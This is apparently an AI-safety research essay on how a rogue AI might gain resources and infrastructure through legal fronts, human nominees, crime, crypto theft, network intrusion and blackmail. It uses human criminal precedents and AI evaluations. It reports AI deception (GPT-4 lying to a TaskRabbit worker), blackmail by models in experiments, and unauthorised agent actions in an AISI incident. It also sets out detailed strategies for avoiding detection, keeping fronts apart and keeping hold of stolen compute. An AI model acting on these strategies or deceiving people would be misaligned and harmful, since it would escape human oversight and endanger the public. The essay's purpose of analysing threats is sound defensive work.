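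When Matthew Barnett shared an early version of Salib and Goldstein's article in 2024, he wrote that it matched many of his thoughts about AI governance. He makes a related proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, where he argues for letting sophisticated AIs own themselves, choose their work and keep what they earn. An AI owned by someone else has few ways to pursue its own goals except by hiding them or escaping, and legal freedom would give it a peaceful alternative. The objection about gathering resources applies to Barnett's proposal too, perhaps more strongly, because an owner could no longer simply switch off an AI that was becoming too rich.

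### Borrowing a person's standing

An AI can do without rights if somebody who has them acts on its behalf. Salib and Goldstein give a small example from the safety testing of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The testers told the model to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that screens out automated visitors. When the worker, who did not know the client was a machine, asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind.

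For a bigger plan, an AI might use a nominee, someone who formally owns property or holds a post while somebody else makes the decisions. The nominee could sign a lease, open an account or buy servers.

The AI cannot enforce its arrangement with the nominee. If the nominee keeps the servers, the AI has no right to sue, and complaining to the police would reveal its plan. This is Salib and Goldstein's game without contracts, where the other party does best by taking the goods and not paying. The AI could make continued cooperation worth more to the nominee than the servers, but that becomes expensive when the property is a data centre. It could also threaten the nominee, but that would give the nominee a reason to report it. For large purchases, an AI would want a form of borrowed standing that did not depend on one person's honesty.

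### Companies that software runs

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows companies with no people in them. He relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners set most of its internal rules in a private operating agreement. In his arrangement, a founder creates an LLC, writes an agreement that it will act as a particular program decides, transfers the program's hardware to the company, and resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts, and nobody inside it can overrule the program. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, and could be a simple online broker of data storage.

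The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not accept such a company. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the detailed rules in the same statute, which provide for periods without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The model act that several states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after dissolution, the company can still sue and sell assets while its business is wound up, which can take years.

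Bayern says that if a court insisted on members, two LLCs could own each other. Alternatively, a company could have a thousand members around the world and require 990 of them to agree to any change. In a piece for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) adds that such a company could probably operate widely if a single jurisdiction permitted it, because other jurisdictions usually apply the law under which a company was formed to its internal affairs.

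Bayern also asks how the question would ever reach a court. He imagines a robot's LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear who has suffered a legal wrong or what a judge should undo. Even if Scherer is right about the statutes, an AI that moved quickly could complete its purchases through a company before any court ruled against it.

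A company without members has the same external obligations as any other. States can regulate, sue or dissolve it, and it would need a lawyer to avoid losing lawsuits by default. An AI could use the company's legal standing to apply for a permit or a grid connection, but it would wait as long as any other applicant.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that a company gives a program an identity, so the program can trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it is a program. Once a program controls a company, it can form more companies and put other programs in charge of them. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because a program without a body is harder to catch than a person and impossible to punish. Regulating them would be difficult, since companies can easily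 move to another jurisdiction and governments compete to register them. American states often cannot find out who controls the companies they register.

Congress tried to deal with anonymity through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's point about anonymity still applies.

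His prediction about crime is weaker. A program lacks a body whether or not it has a company, and forming a company gives it assets that a court can seize. The program mainly gains a disguise, whose value depends on how long it lasts. Bayern also answers fears of this kind by pointing out that people already abuse ordinary LLCs, for example to hide who owns expensive flats, and nobody concludes that LLCs are absurd. He thinks the law should respond to actual abuses instead of forbidding a form of company. That is reasonable for fraud, which courts can punish afterwards, but no court could correct a successful takeover.

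Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a compromise called the A-corp, a company that AIs run and humans own. Every act would then trace back to a human owner, and the AIs would control computing power and other resources that they could lose if a court held the company liable. They predict that AIs in charge of an A-corp will share control only with AIs that have the same goals. Each company would then behave like a single agent, which would make it easier to hold responsible but would also make a company of misaligned AIs more united.

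Bayern and LoPucki argue mainly from statutes and hypothetical cases. Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2025 with the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a mild real example of an AI doing business under existing companies' legal standing. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The model managed the shop poorly, losing money and at one point promising to deliver products in person. Everyone involved knew it was an AI, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an AI could borrow a company's standing secretly.

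### A human precedent

International sanctions largely prevent North Koreans from working for Western companies, so North Korea has had thousands of programmers obtain remote jobs under false or stolen identities. A United Nations panel of experts estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

The programmers needed help from people inside the United States. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept employers' laptops in her home so that the programmers appeared to be working from there. The scheme ran for about three years and, according to the US Justice Department, used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

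Other cases involved companies as well as individuals. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. It also charged a group whose American members had set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make overseas programmers look like employees of legitimate businesses. That November it announced five guilty pleas in schemes that had affected more than 136 American companies.

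These cases show that people with no right to work in a country can earn money there for years, and that one local helper can give them access to hundreds of employers. But the arrangement is vulnerable. When investigators found Chapman, they found the laptops, the payments and the names of the employers in one place. Prosecutions also cover only the schemes that failed, so we cannot tell from them how long a typical one lasts.

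An AI would have some advantages over the North Korean programmers, since it could hold many jobs at once and would not need to sleep. But the programmers have a government that can recruit helpers and move money for them, while an AI would have to find its own helpers and ways to move money.

### Do bans on AI personhood close this route?

Some American states have ruled out legal standing for AIs. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) considers it plausible that AIs could gain recognition through lawyers arguing that they deserve rights by analogy with business corporations, which already have them. Laws like Idaho's and Utah's could block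 that route.

The bans would prevent an AI in those states from owning a data centre in its own name. But they do not obviously prevent a company from owning one and following an AI's instructions, because the company is a legal person and the AI claims no rights for itself. Utah's courts might have to decide whether recognising one of Bayern's memberless companies amounts to recognising the program that runs it. Even if it did, the AI could use an ordinary company with a human member.

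Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would deny AIs personhood and property, and also bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. This comes closer to addressing Bayern's method, since an openly AI-run company would need a human in charge. That human could refuse an order, steal from the company or talk to the police, and prosecutors could threaten them with prison, as they did with Chapman.

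Bans like these mainly make an AI depend on people. That is a real obstacle if the AI cannot find a willing or gullible helper, but it needs no legal permission to find one, and each helper may serve many purposes. The Ohio bill would also be hard to enforce against a human director who approved whatever the software proposed. Directors may lawfully take advice, so a prosecutor would have to prove that this one had stopped making the decisions.

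## What does lawful cover give that crime does not?

An AI that has found a company or a helper to act through still has to decide how much of its plan to carry out openly. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, explains why it might want some lawful property. Karnofsky imagines AIs with roughly human abilities that work together against humanity. He assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

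In Karnofsky's scenario, people own the computers the AIs run on and can switch them off. The AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might give human allies valuable inventions or advice on making money, and in return ask them to rent servers and buy land. Because the site would officially belong to humans, he argues, the authorities could find it very hard to recognise the danger and respond. If only a few AIs existed, outsiders might see only a group of people renting servers to run a trading business.

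In this account, the AIs use legality as a disguise. They recruit allies through deception, blackmail and threats as well as honest promises. They might also break into a company's servers and fake the work they are supposed to be doing there, and would then need no property of their own at first. Karnofsky adds that a headquarters could eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, after which its legal ownership would hardly matter.

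His argument is mainly about avoiding detection. Lawful organisations also seem to grow larger than criminal ones and get more cooperation from outsiders. Human criminals have had to do without these advantages or get them by deception, so their history is a rough test of how much each one matters.

### Scale

In the mid-1970s the economist Peter Reuter and his colleague Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York. Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* draws on police files, confiscated records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. It describes many small, often short-lived firms in markets that official reports had long said the Mafia controlled. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not find and coerce all its competitors.

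*The Organization of Illegal Markets*, Reuter's 1985 essay for the National Institute of Justice, explains why he would expect the same in other cities. When a product is illegal, courts will not enforce the seller's contracts, police can seize his assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. His employees become a threat, because they know the most about him and the police will usually let a minor figure go in return for evidence against a more important one. A heroin wholesaler may therefore hide his name from the people who dilute the drug, and tell his helpers about a deal only on the evening it happens. This keeps work groups small and makes them expensive to manage. The seller can secure loyalty with high wages or with violence, but if he uses violence, workers want extra pay for the risk that he will wrongly suspect them.

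Reuter thinks the lack of outside credit may matter most. An airline can borrow to buy planes because auditors check its books and the bank can repossess the planes. A bookmaker keeps few records, and no reputable auditor would vouch for them. A careful bookmaker cannot prove he is careful, so lenders offer him the same terms as a reckless one and he decides not to borrow. The remaining borrowers are worse risks on average, so lenders raise their rates, and the market may shrink until only the riskiest still borrow. Most illegal firms therefore have to grow out of their own profits. They also cannot advertise without alerting the police, and they lose most of their value when the founder dies or goes to prison, so they can grow only for the length of one person's career.

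The theory predicts that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, but some could still be large. Reuter accepts that single groups have controlled some illegal markets. In Miami around 1950, for example, criminals used the police, in effect, to license and tax bookmakers. He also says that a shortage of credit may do little to limit heroin importers, who can double their capital with each successful deal.

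Mexico's drug cartels are far larger than anything Reuter found in New York. Rafael Prieto-Curiel and two colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that the cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in total, and lost so many to killings and arrests that they had to recruit at least 350 people a week to avoid collapse. Secrecy and risk also cost money. According to Reuter, the price of heroin in the early 1980s could rise a hundredfold between production and final sale, and most of the cost of distributing it was pay for the distributors.

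Members of large criminal organisations also risk being exploited by their bosses. Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, argue that criminals form hierarchies in trades that newcomers can easily enter, because a boss can stop members from undercutting one another. But the boss can also enrich himself at their expense, so criminals do without one where there is less to gain from fixing prices. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, conclude that criminal organisations are not enormously profitable, even though some control markets and people's lives much as governments do. Crime can evidently reach a large scale without legal status, but at a serious disadvantage.

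Most of these problems come from employing humans. Copies of an AI would need no wages and have no fear of prison, and a copy that shared the others' goals would gain nothing by informing on them. The AI could replace a lost worker by running another copy, and it would not be limited to one human career. It also need not sell anything illegal, so it would have no customers to win over. Hardware would still be a problem, because police could seize the servers, and engineers who examined a captured copy might learn about the whole plan even without its cooperation. No bank would knowingly lend a secret organisation the money for a data centre, so an AI without lawful cover would have to steal it, as hackers have stolen very large sums, or start small and grow out of its earnings.

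Criminals can also run a lawful business beside the criminal one. American prosecutors say that the Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, did this. In October 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against its founder, Chen Zhi, for conspiring to commit fraud and launder money (*Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*). According to the charges, the group had run dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries since about 2015. It worked openly in property, finance and consumer services, and allegedly also ran, in secret, compounds where trafficked workers had to cheat strangers online out of their savings. The government also sued to keep 127,271 bitcoin already in American custody, then worth about $15 billion. It was the largest forfeiture case the department had ever brought. The Prince Group has rejected the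 allegations (Young, Davies and Yan, 2026, *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia's Prince Group*).

If the allegations are true, the group's lawful half had much of what Reuter's bookmakers lacked. It had a well-known brand, a bank, and companies that could own land and sign contracts. But crime also funded the lawful half. Prosecutors quote Chen boasting that the group's bitcoin-mining business was very profitable "because there is no cost", and say the business ran on money stolen from victims. We therefore can't tell from this case how large the group would have grown by lawful means alone. The case does suggest that combining lawful and criminal business can get around the limits Reuter describes, which matters because an AI could combine them too.

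### Cooperation

An electricity company will supply a customer who passes its checks and pays the bill, without having to know the customer's plans or think they are good. Landlords, equipment dealers, repair firms and, up to a point, banks work the same way. A known criminal has to bribe, deceive or frighten such people, or do without them. The agent in AISI's test had to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code and still failed, but a company ordering server racks would not have to press anyone.

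The Prince Group seems to have had a lot of routine help. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks* (2025) describes Chen's associates dealing with banks, officials and other "witting and unwitting partners". A company he controlled leased an island in Palau for 99 years and was building a luxury resort there. The Justice Department says the group's profits paid for a Picasso bought through a New York auction house. The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) reports that his top associates held significant assets in Singapore.

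These examples vary in how much they prove. An auction house that sells a painting to an apparently wealthy businessman is probably doing ordinary business. The Palau lease is less clear, because the Treasury says a local hotel owner who helped to obtain it was a known go-between for organised crime. If so, the company had a lawful form but still needed a criminal contact to get the lease.

An AI workforce would need less of this cooperation, because it could write its own software, keep accounts, draft contracts and trade on financial markets. Without capable robots, it would still need people to install servers and repair the cooling system. It would also still need chips and electricity, which other people make and control. It could buy these lawfully or take them.

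The value of lawful cover depends on how many outsiders the plan involves. In a made-up example, each person who knowingly helps a criminal plan has a 2% chance of reporting it, while each person who serves an apparently lawful client has a 0.1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the client.

| Outsiders the plan needs | Chance that nobody reports an openly criminal plan | Chance that nobody reports an apparently lawful one |
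|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 82% |
| 40 | 45% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |

Lawful cover is close to essential when a plan involves 200 outsiders. With only five, it adds less than ten percentage points to the chance of success, and an AI might reasonably decide that this is not worth a long wait for permits. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which overstates the criminal plan's chances if its helpers know one another and one of them loses their nerve. It also assumes that every report stops the plan, although police ignore some reports.

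The two kinds of plan also tend to need different numbers of people. Building a data centre involves hundreds of contractors, suppliers and officials. AIs that hide on a company's existing servers, as in Karnofsky's second method, might need no outside help for months. So lawful cover is most valuable for large physical projects, which also face the longest legal delays.

Cover also works only for requests an ordinary client might make. A respectable company can buy chemicals, rent a warehouse or open an account, but it cannot get a bank to hand over other people's deposits or a general to give up command of his troops. For those steps, the AI would need persuasion, theft or force.

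### Avoiding detection

Investigators cannot look into everyone, so they start where something seems wrong. A registered organisation with a plausible purpose gives them less reason to investigate, and its legal status may make them cautious even when they do have a reason.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is an extreme example. The *Timeline of Events in the "Aum Affair"* records that Tokyo's government recognised it as a religious corporation in August 1989. Three months later, members of the group killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and infant son. Police investigating the family's disappearance found an Aum badge in their home but decided that they had too little evidence to arrest anyone.

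Over the next few years Aum bought the raw materials for sarin, a nerve agent, through front companies that looked like ordinary businesses to their suppliers, and made the sarin on its own premises. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traces the group's murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to the date of its legal charter.

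Critics later accused the police of being reluctant to investigate a registered religion. If they were right, registration gave Aum a strong form of lawful cover, one that protected it even after suspicion fell on it. But registration cannot explain every failure. The police ignored one family's pleas to rescue a man whom the group had abducted for his property, on the grounds that he was with his daughter, a member. They could have given the same excuse if the group had been unregistered. It is hard to say how many of those years Aum owed to its legal status rather than to poor police work. The status did not last once the authorities turned against Aum. Prosecutors asked a court to dissolve the corporation in June 1995, which it did that October.

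The years of freedom did not make Aum good at building weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, focuses on the group's efforts to produce chemical and biological agents and the difficulties it met. The first edition (2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the group. A more capable organisation could have done much more in the same time, which is one reason the death toll of past plots is a poor guide to what an AI might achieve behind a similar front.

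The Prince Group lasted longer, about ten years from its founding to the American charges. An FBI official said that it had evaded detection for years, but secrecy only partly explains why it lasted. In 2022, when investigators broke up a money-laundering network in New York, the FBI identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at compounds linked to the group. The sanctions and charges came three years later. Prosecutors also allege that Chen and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to keep the police away.

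Bribes of this kind protect an organisation only from the officials who take them. Reuter makes this point about New York, where only the city police were responsible for illegal gambling in 1950, but at least three other agencies could investigate it by 1970. Bribing one agency no longer kept a gambling operation safe and could even alert the others. Chen's alleged influence abroad likewise did not stop the FBI. If an AI had sites in several countries, a friendly government could protect the site on its own territory while its neighbours closed the rest.

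Karnofsky expects that people might see an AI headquarters gathering resources and behaving unethically without grasping how dangerous it was. The Prince Group suggests that this is realistic, since the conglomerate still had a bank and a brand after journalists had linked it to scam compounds. Lawful cover might give an AI extra time even after someone had noticed it.

The two cases provide a rough check on the monthly risks of discovery assumed in the earlier server example. Aum lasted 67 months from its registration to the subway attack, which implies about a 1.5% risk of being discovered and stopped each month, if the risk was constant. The Prince Group's ten years imply about 0.8%. Both are higher than the 0.5% assumed for an outwardly lawful purchase. At these rates, an AI that spent four years buying a data centre and four years using it would have a 23% to 46% chance of staying undiscovered,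 instead of 62%. That is still better than the 9% chance for four years on stolen servers, though the figure for theft remains made up.

Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and these two are a biased sample. We have detailed records of Aum and the Prince Group because both were eventually exposed. A front that was never exposed would not appear in the records, so the true risk of exposure could be much lower. On the other hand, a front that police close within weeks rarely becomes famous, so looking at two famous fronts that lasted for years makes the risk seem smaller than it is for a typical front.

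Humans ran both Aum and the Prince Group, and an AI could do better or worse than they did. Both groups left a steady stream of victims, whose relatives and lawyers complained. An AI whose company only ran servers and paid its bills would give nobody a reason to complain until very late in the plan. But it might make mistakes that a human criminal would not, and its computers could keep records of everything it did.

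Lawful cover becomes a liability once it fails, because registered companies leave records. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned 146 targets connected with the Prince Group, including 117 affiliated businesses, most of them offshore shells with no apparent commercial activity. Several of the group's companies shared an address in Singapore. The Treasury added nine people and 26 companies in June 2026, and reported in *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* that countries around the world had seized or frozen assets worth billions of dollars.

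Chen, who is wanted by American prosecutors, lost his Cambodian citizenship in January 2026. Chinese police escorted him from Phnom Penh to China on 7 January, according to Global Times' *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed after ringleader and key members* (2026). They formally arrested him in July, and Chinese prosecutors added a charge of intentional injury, which could carry the death penalty (Zhang, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*, 2026).

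A thief who uses somebody else's servers leaves no deeds or company filings to follow. But Chen kept the bitcoin outside the banking system, held through private keys (the secret codes that control it), and the American government still ended up with it.

How much an AI would lose if its cover were exposed depends on whether it had other, unconnected fronts. If all its companies shared directors, addresses or bank accounts, investigators who discovered one would find the others. A cautious AI would set up several fronts with no visible connection, so that if it lost one, it would lose only one site. Each front would need its own helpers, registrations and permits, but the AI could apply for all the registrations and permits at once. The precaution would therefore require extra money and helpers more than extra time.

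## How far can theft, hacking and coercion go on their own?

An AI that set up no fronts would have to take what it needed, or frighten people into handing it over. Money is probably the easiest thing to take. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $3.4 billion in crypto thefts in 2025, according to Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published at the end of October 2026, attributes $7.4 billion of that year's thefts to North Korea, or 85% of the world total. That implies about $8.7 billion in thefts worldwide in ten months, already much more than in all of 2025.

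Online fraud brings in more, but from far more victims. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that the FBI received more than a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, including $17.7 billion from fraud. The average loss per complaint was about $20,000. True losses must be higher, because the FBI counts only crimes reported to it and, as CyberScoop notes, an unknown number of victims never report them.

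An AI with many copies could commit many frauds at once, but each would give a victim reason to complain. Robbing a cryptocurrency exchange brings in far more per crime, but large successes are rare. TRM counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, and five of them accounted for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. The other 95 averaged about $39 million.

### A twenty-minute theft

In February 2025 hackers took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in what Fortune (2025) described as the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea. Within a month the thieves had converted 86% of the stolen ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, into bitcoin, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. This didn't mean they had spent the money, and investigators can often trace stolen coins from one currency to the other because both have public records of every payment.

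The record lasted 20 months, until hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, another exchange, on 29 October 2026. TRM reports that most of it left within about 20 minutes. The FBI again blamed North Korea (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft equaled 30% of all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

Part of the money was in dollar tokens, which are cryptocurrencies that a company issues and promises to exchange for dollars. The company can block any account that holds them. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the issuer Tether froze $971 million in tokens 37 minutes after the main withdrawals, and that another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) reports that the freezes began about 54 minutes after the first withdrawals. Before the freezes,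 the thieves exchanged $325 million of dollar tokens for $285 million of ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. They accepted a 12% loss to do this in under 20 minutes.

Issuers and others eventually froze nearly $2.7 billion. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that two weeks after the theft, the Justice Department had a court's permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of this. The court acted much more slowly than the companies, but the delay did not help the thieves because they could no longer move that money.

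On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), citing the analysis firm Elliptic, put the frozen amount at $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Another $2.35 billion was still in accounts that investigators had linked to the attack, and $149 million had gone into services that make coins harder to trace, which leaves about $1 billion unaccounted for. The theft took minutes, but more than three weeks later investigators still knew where most of the money the thieves controlled was. The thieves may be waiting for attention to fade. An AI with a longer plan could also wait, but it couldn't use the money in the meantime.

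### Is the crime or the spending easier to stop?

In online discussions, AI safety researchers have disagreed about how far crime could take an AI that might survive on the internet without human help. Some accept that crime would be hard to prevent but expect that authorities could fairly easily stop such an AI from paying for computing power. They add that a larger operation is easier to find and shut down. Others reply that people sell and rent out advanced chips all over the world, often without asking many questions, and that some countries would keep lax rules even if the United States and its allies tightened theirs. They also argue that an AI could split itself into many independent groups, as hacker networks and insurgencies that survived very expensive efforts to eliminate them have done.

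The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The second claims only that such AIs would be hard to shut down completely. It concedes that governments could deny them access to most of the world's chips, and that the AIs would then fall well behind the leading AI companies unless those companies slowed down.

The Binance theft gives the first side some support. The withdrawals took 20 minutes, but the thieves then spent days disguising the money through thousands of apparently automated transactions. The FBI published a list of their accounts and urged exchanges to block payments from them. The criminal economy as a whole is better evidence for the other side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. At that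 rate, these networks would need about eight weeks to launder the $2.4 billion from Binance that nobody can freeze, if they took no other customers.

North Korea relies heavily on professional launderers to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, The Record reports. An AI that hired them would again depend on people, and these people are more likely than most to rob their clients. But a government wants ordinary money for many kinds of purchases, while an AI might want little besides servers. The AI could skip some of the conversion if it found a server company that accepted the coins directly.

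Controls on spending therefore seem more likely to limit the size of a rogue AI's operation than to end it. If it needed only a few dozen servers, some seller would probably take its money. It would have much more trouble spending a billion dollars on chips without anyone asking where the money came from.

### Rented and stolen computers

At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per advanced chip, the $39 million from one of North Korea's more ordinary thefts would rent about 1,500 chips for a year, and the unfreezable money from Binance would rent about 90,000. A rental company might fill the smaller order routinely but would want to know a great deal about a customer who placed the larger one.

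Stolen computing power costs nothing and involves no customer checks. But the AI can use only as much as owners won't notice, and owners of expensive chips tend to keep them busy and monitor their performance. The AI also depends on the owner to repair a broken machine without checking what it is running, whereas rented machines come with technicians who replace broken parts.

Reliability matters more for a large model, because one copy may need several servers working together. Suppose a copy needs ten stolen servers, and the AI has a 5% chance of losing each one in a given month. The chance that all ten last the month is about 60%. If the servers are rented and the monthly risk for each is 0.5%, that chance rises to about 95%.

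The AI could close most of this gap by stealing spare servers. If it had twelve servers and needed any ten of them, it would have enough at the end of the month 98% of the time, assuming that the losses are independent. But if one company owned all twelve, the AI would probably lose them all after a single discovery. Spreading them over many owners would make the copy slower, because its parts would have to exchange data over longer distances.

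In 2025 AI models were better at renting computers than at keeping access to them. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divided self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining money, copying a model to new machines and keeping access to those machines. It tested seven models in closed environments with simulated services. For 15 of the 20 kinds, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task. With the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true for only nine kinds.

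The models navigated the websites of server companies, chose machines of the right size and handled cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that, without human help, the models would face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system. It expected later models to do much better on the identity check as image generation improved.

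### Breaking in and staying in

AI models have since quickly become better at breaking into networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, and consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its design. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike the April network, has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help.

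| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models were given a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models did original security research, which the institute had not seen models do before in its simulations. Some news reports contrasted the fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months the institute had spent building the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one, so we can't infer from it how fast human attackers would have been.

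The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold, although they had no login details. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One built-in Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute regards the result as a minimum, since the models might have done better with more time, money or human guidance.

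GPT-6 Astra did less well in another test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The institute's network was also hardened, so either the two testers define "hardened" differently or the setup error made a large difference. In the next version of its test, the institute plans to separate the two stages by starting some runs outside the network and others from a foothold inside it.

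For a takeover, keeping access to systems matters as much as gaining it, but there is less evidence on whether models can keep it. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at finding and exploiting weaknesses in 100% of tests, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate at evasion was almost the same, at 52% compared with 51%. The AI Security Institute noted in April that models in its simulations are not penalized for setting off alarms, so they have no reason to be careful. A model that had to stay unnoticed would probably work more slowly.

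In the AISI incident of July 2026, the agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July. The security team noticed unusual traffic about three days later, on the 28th, even though the institute was not using any monitoring designed to watch the agents. The team ended every run within an hour of the alarm. A single case cannot establish a rate, and these agents were trying to solve a task rather than survive for months.

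An AI that wants information may not need to stay in a system long, because it can copy designs, messages or another company's AI model and leave. The owner still has the original and might never notice the theft. An owner who does notice cannot freeze the copy or get it back, as Tether could with stolen tokens. Theft therefore supplies information more completely than it supplies anything else, though some information goes out of date, and the plans for a chip factory are of little use without the factory.

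### What threats can obtain

An AI could try to use blackmail or threats to get things that depend on a particular person, such as a signature, access to a building, or a decision not to report something. Models have resorted to blackmail in experiments, but crimes by humans are better evidence of how victims react.

The FBI received 89,129 complaints of extortion in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports more than 75,000 complaints of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release revealing images, usually to get more of them. The two counts may overlap. Many victims evidently go to the authorities even when the subject is embarrassing, but we cannot tell what proportion do, because nobody knows how many pay or obey without reporting it.

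A blackmailer has trouble making a believable promise to stop, because they still know the secret after the victim obeys and can demand something else. A victim who foresees this may decide that going to the police early would be better than years of obedience. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer can publish the secret, but then has nothing left to threaten that person with. Blackmail should therefore work best for a single demand that the victim can meet quickly and alone. It is a poor way to get months of skilled work, since frightened people can stall, make deliberate mistakes or confide in somebody.

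Each person an AI threatens might report it. If one in ten victims does, an AI that threatens seven people has a slightly better than even chance that at least one of them will. The damage to its plan depends on what that person knows, and the most useful demands would reveal the most. An anonymous demand for money could have come from any of thousands of criminals, but if somebody demands that an engineer disable a safety system at a power station, the police will want to know why.

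People can obstruct an AI without understanding what they are dealing with. In the AISI incident, a maintainer turned down the malicious code, and a member of the public who also suspected it opened it only in a secure environment. The agent relied on deception and persistence, not blackmail, but it still had to contact people, and it needed only one of them to be careless. The institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

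Coercion could shorten legal delays. A threatened official might take a day to approve a permit that normally takes a year. But a large project needs approvals from several offices, and colleagues or neighbours might ask why one went through so fast. If the threat were discovered, a court could cancel the permit after the AI had spent money on construction. Threats are more useful where one person can do something irreversible, like handing over a secret, than where the AI needs a decision to remain in force for years.

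### Factories, suppliers and secure possession

A thief can move stolen money and files anywhere but can't move a power station or chip factory, and people notice when somebody takes one over. The AI couldn't easily build its own with stolen money either. The $2.4 billion left from the largest cryptocurrency theft ever is less than half of one percent of the $500 billion planned for the Stargate data center project. To build in secret, the AI would also have to hide construction sites that Epoch AI can watch by satellite.

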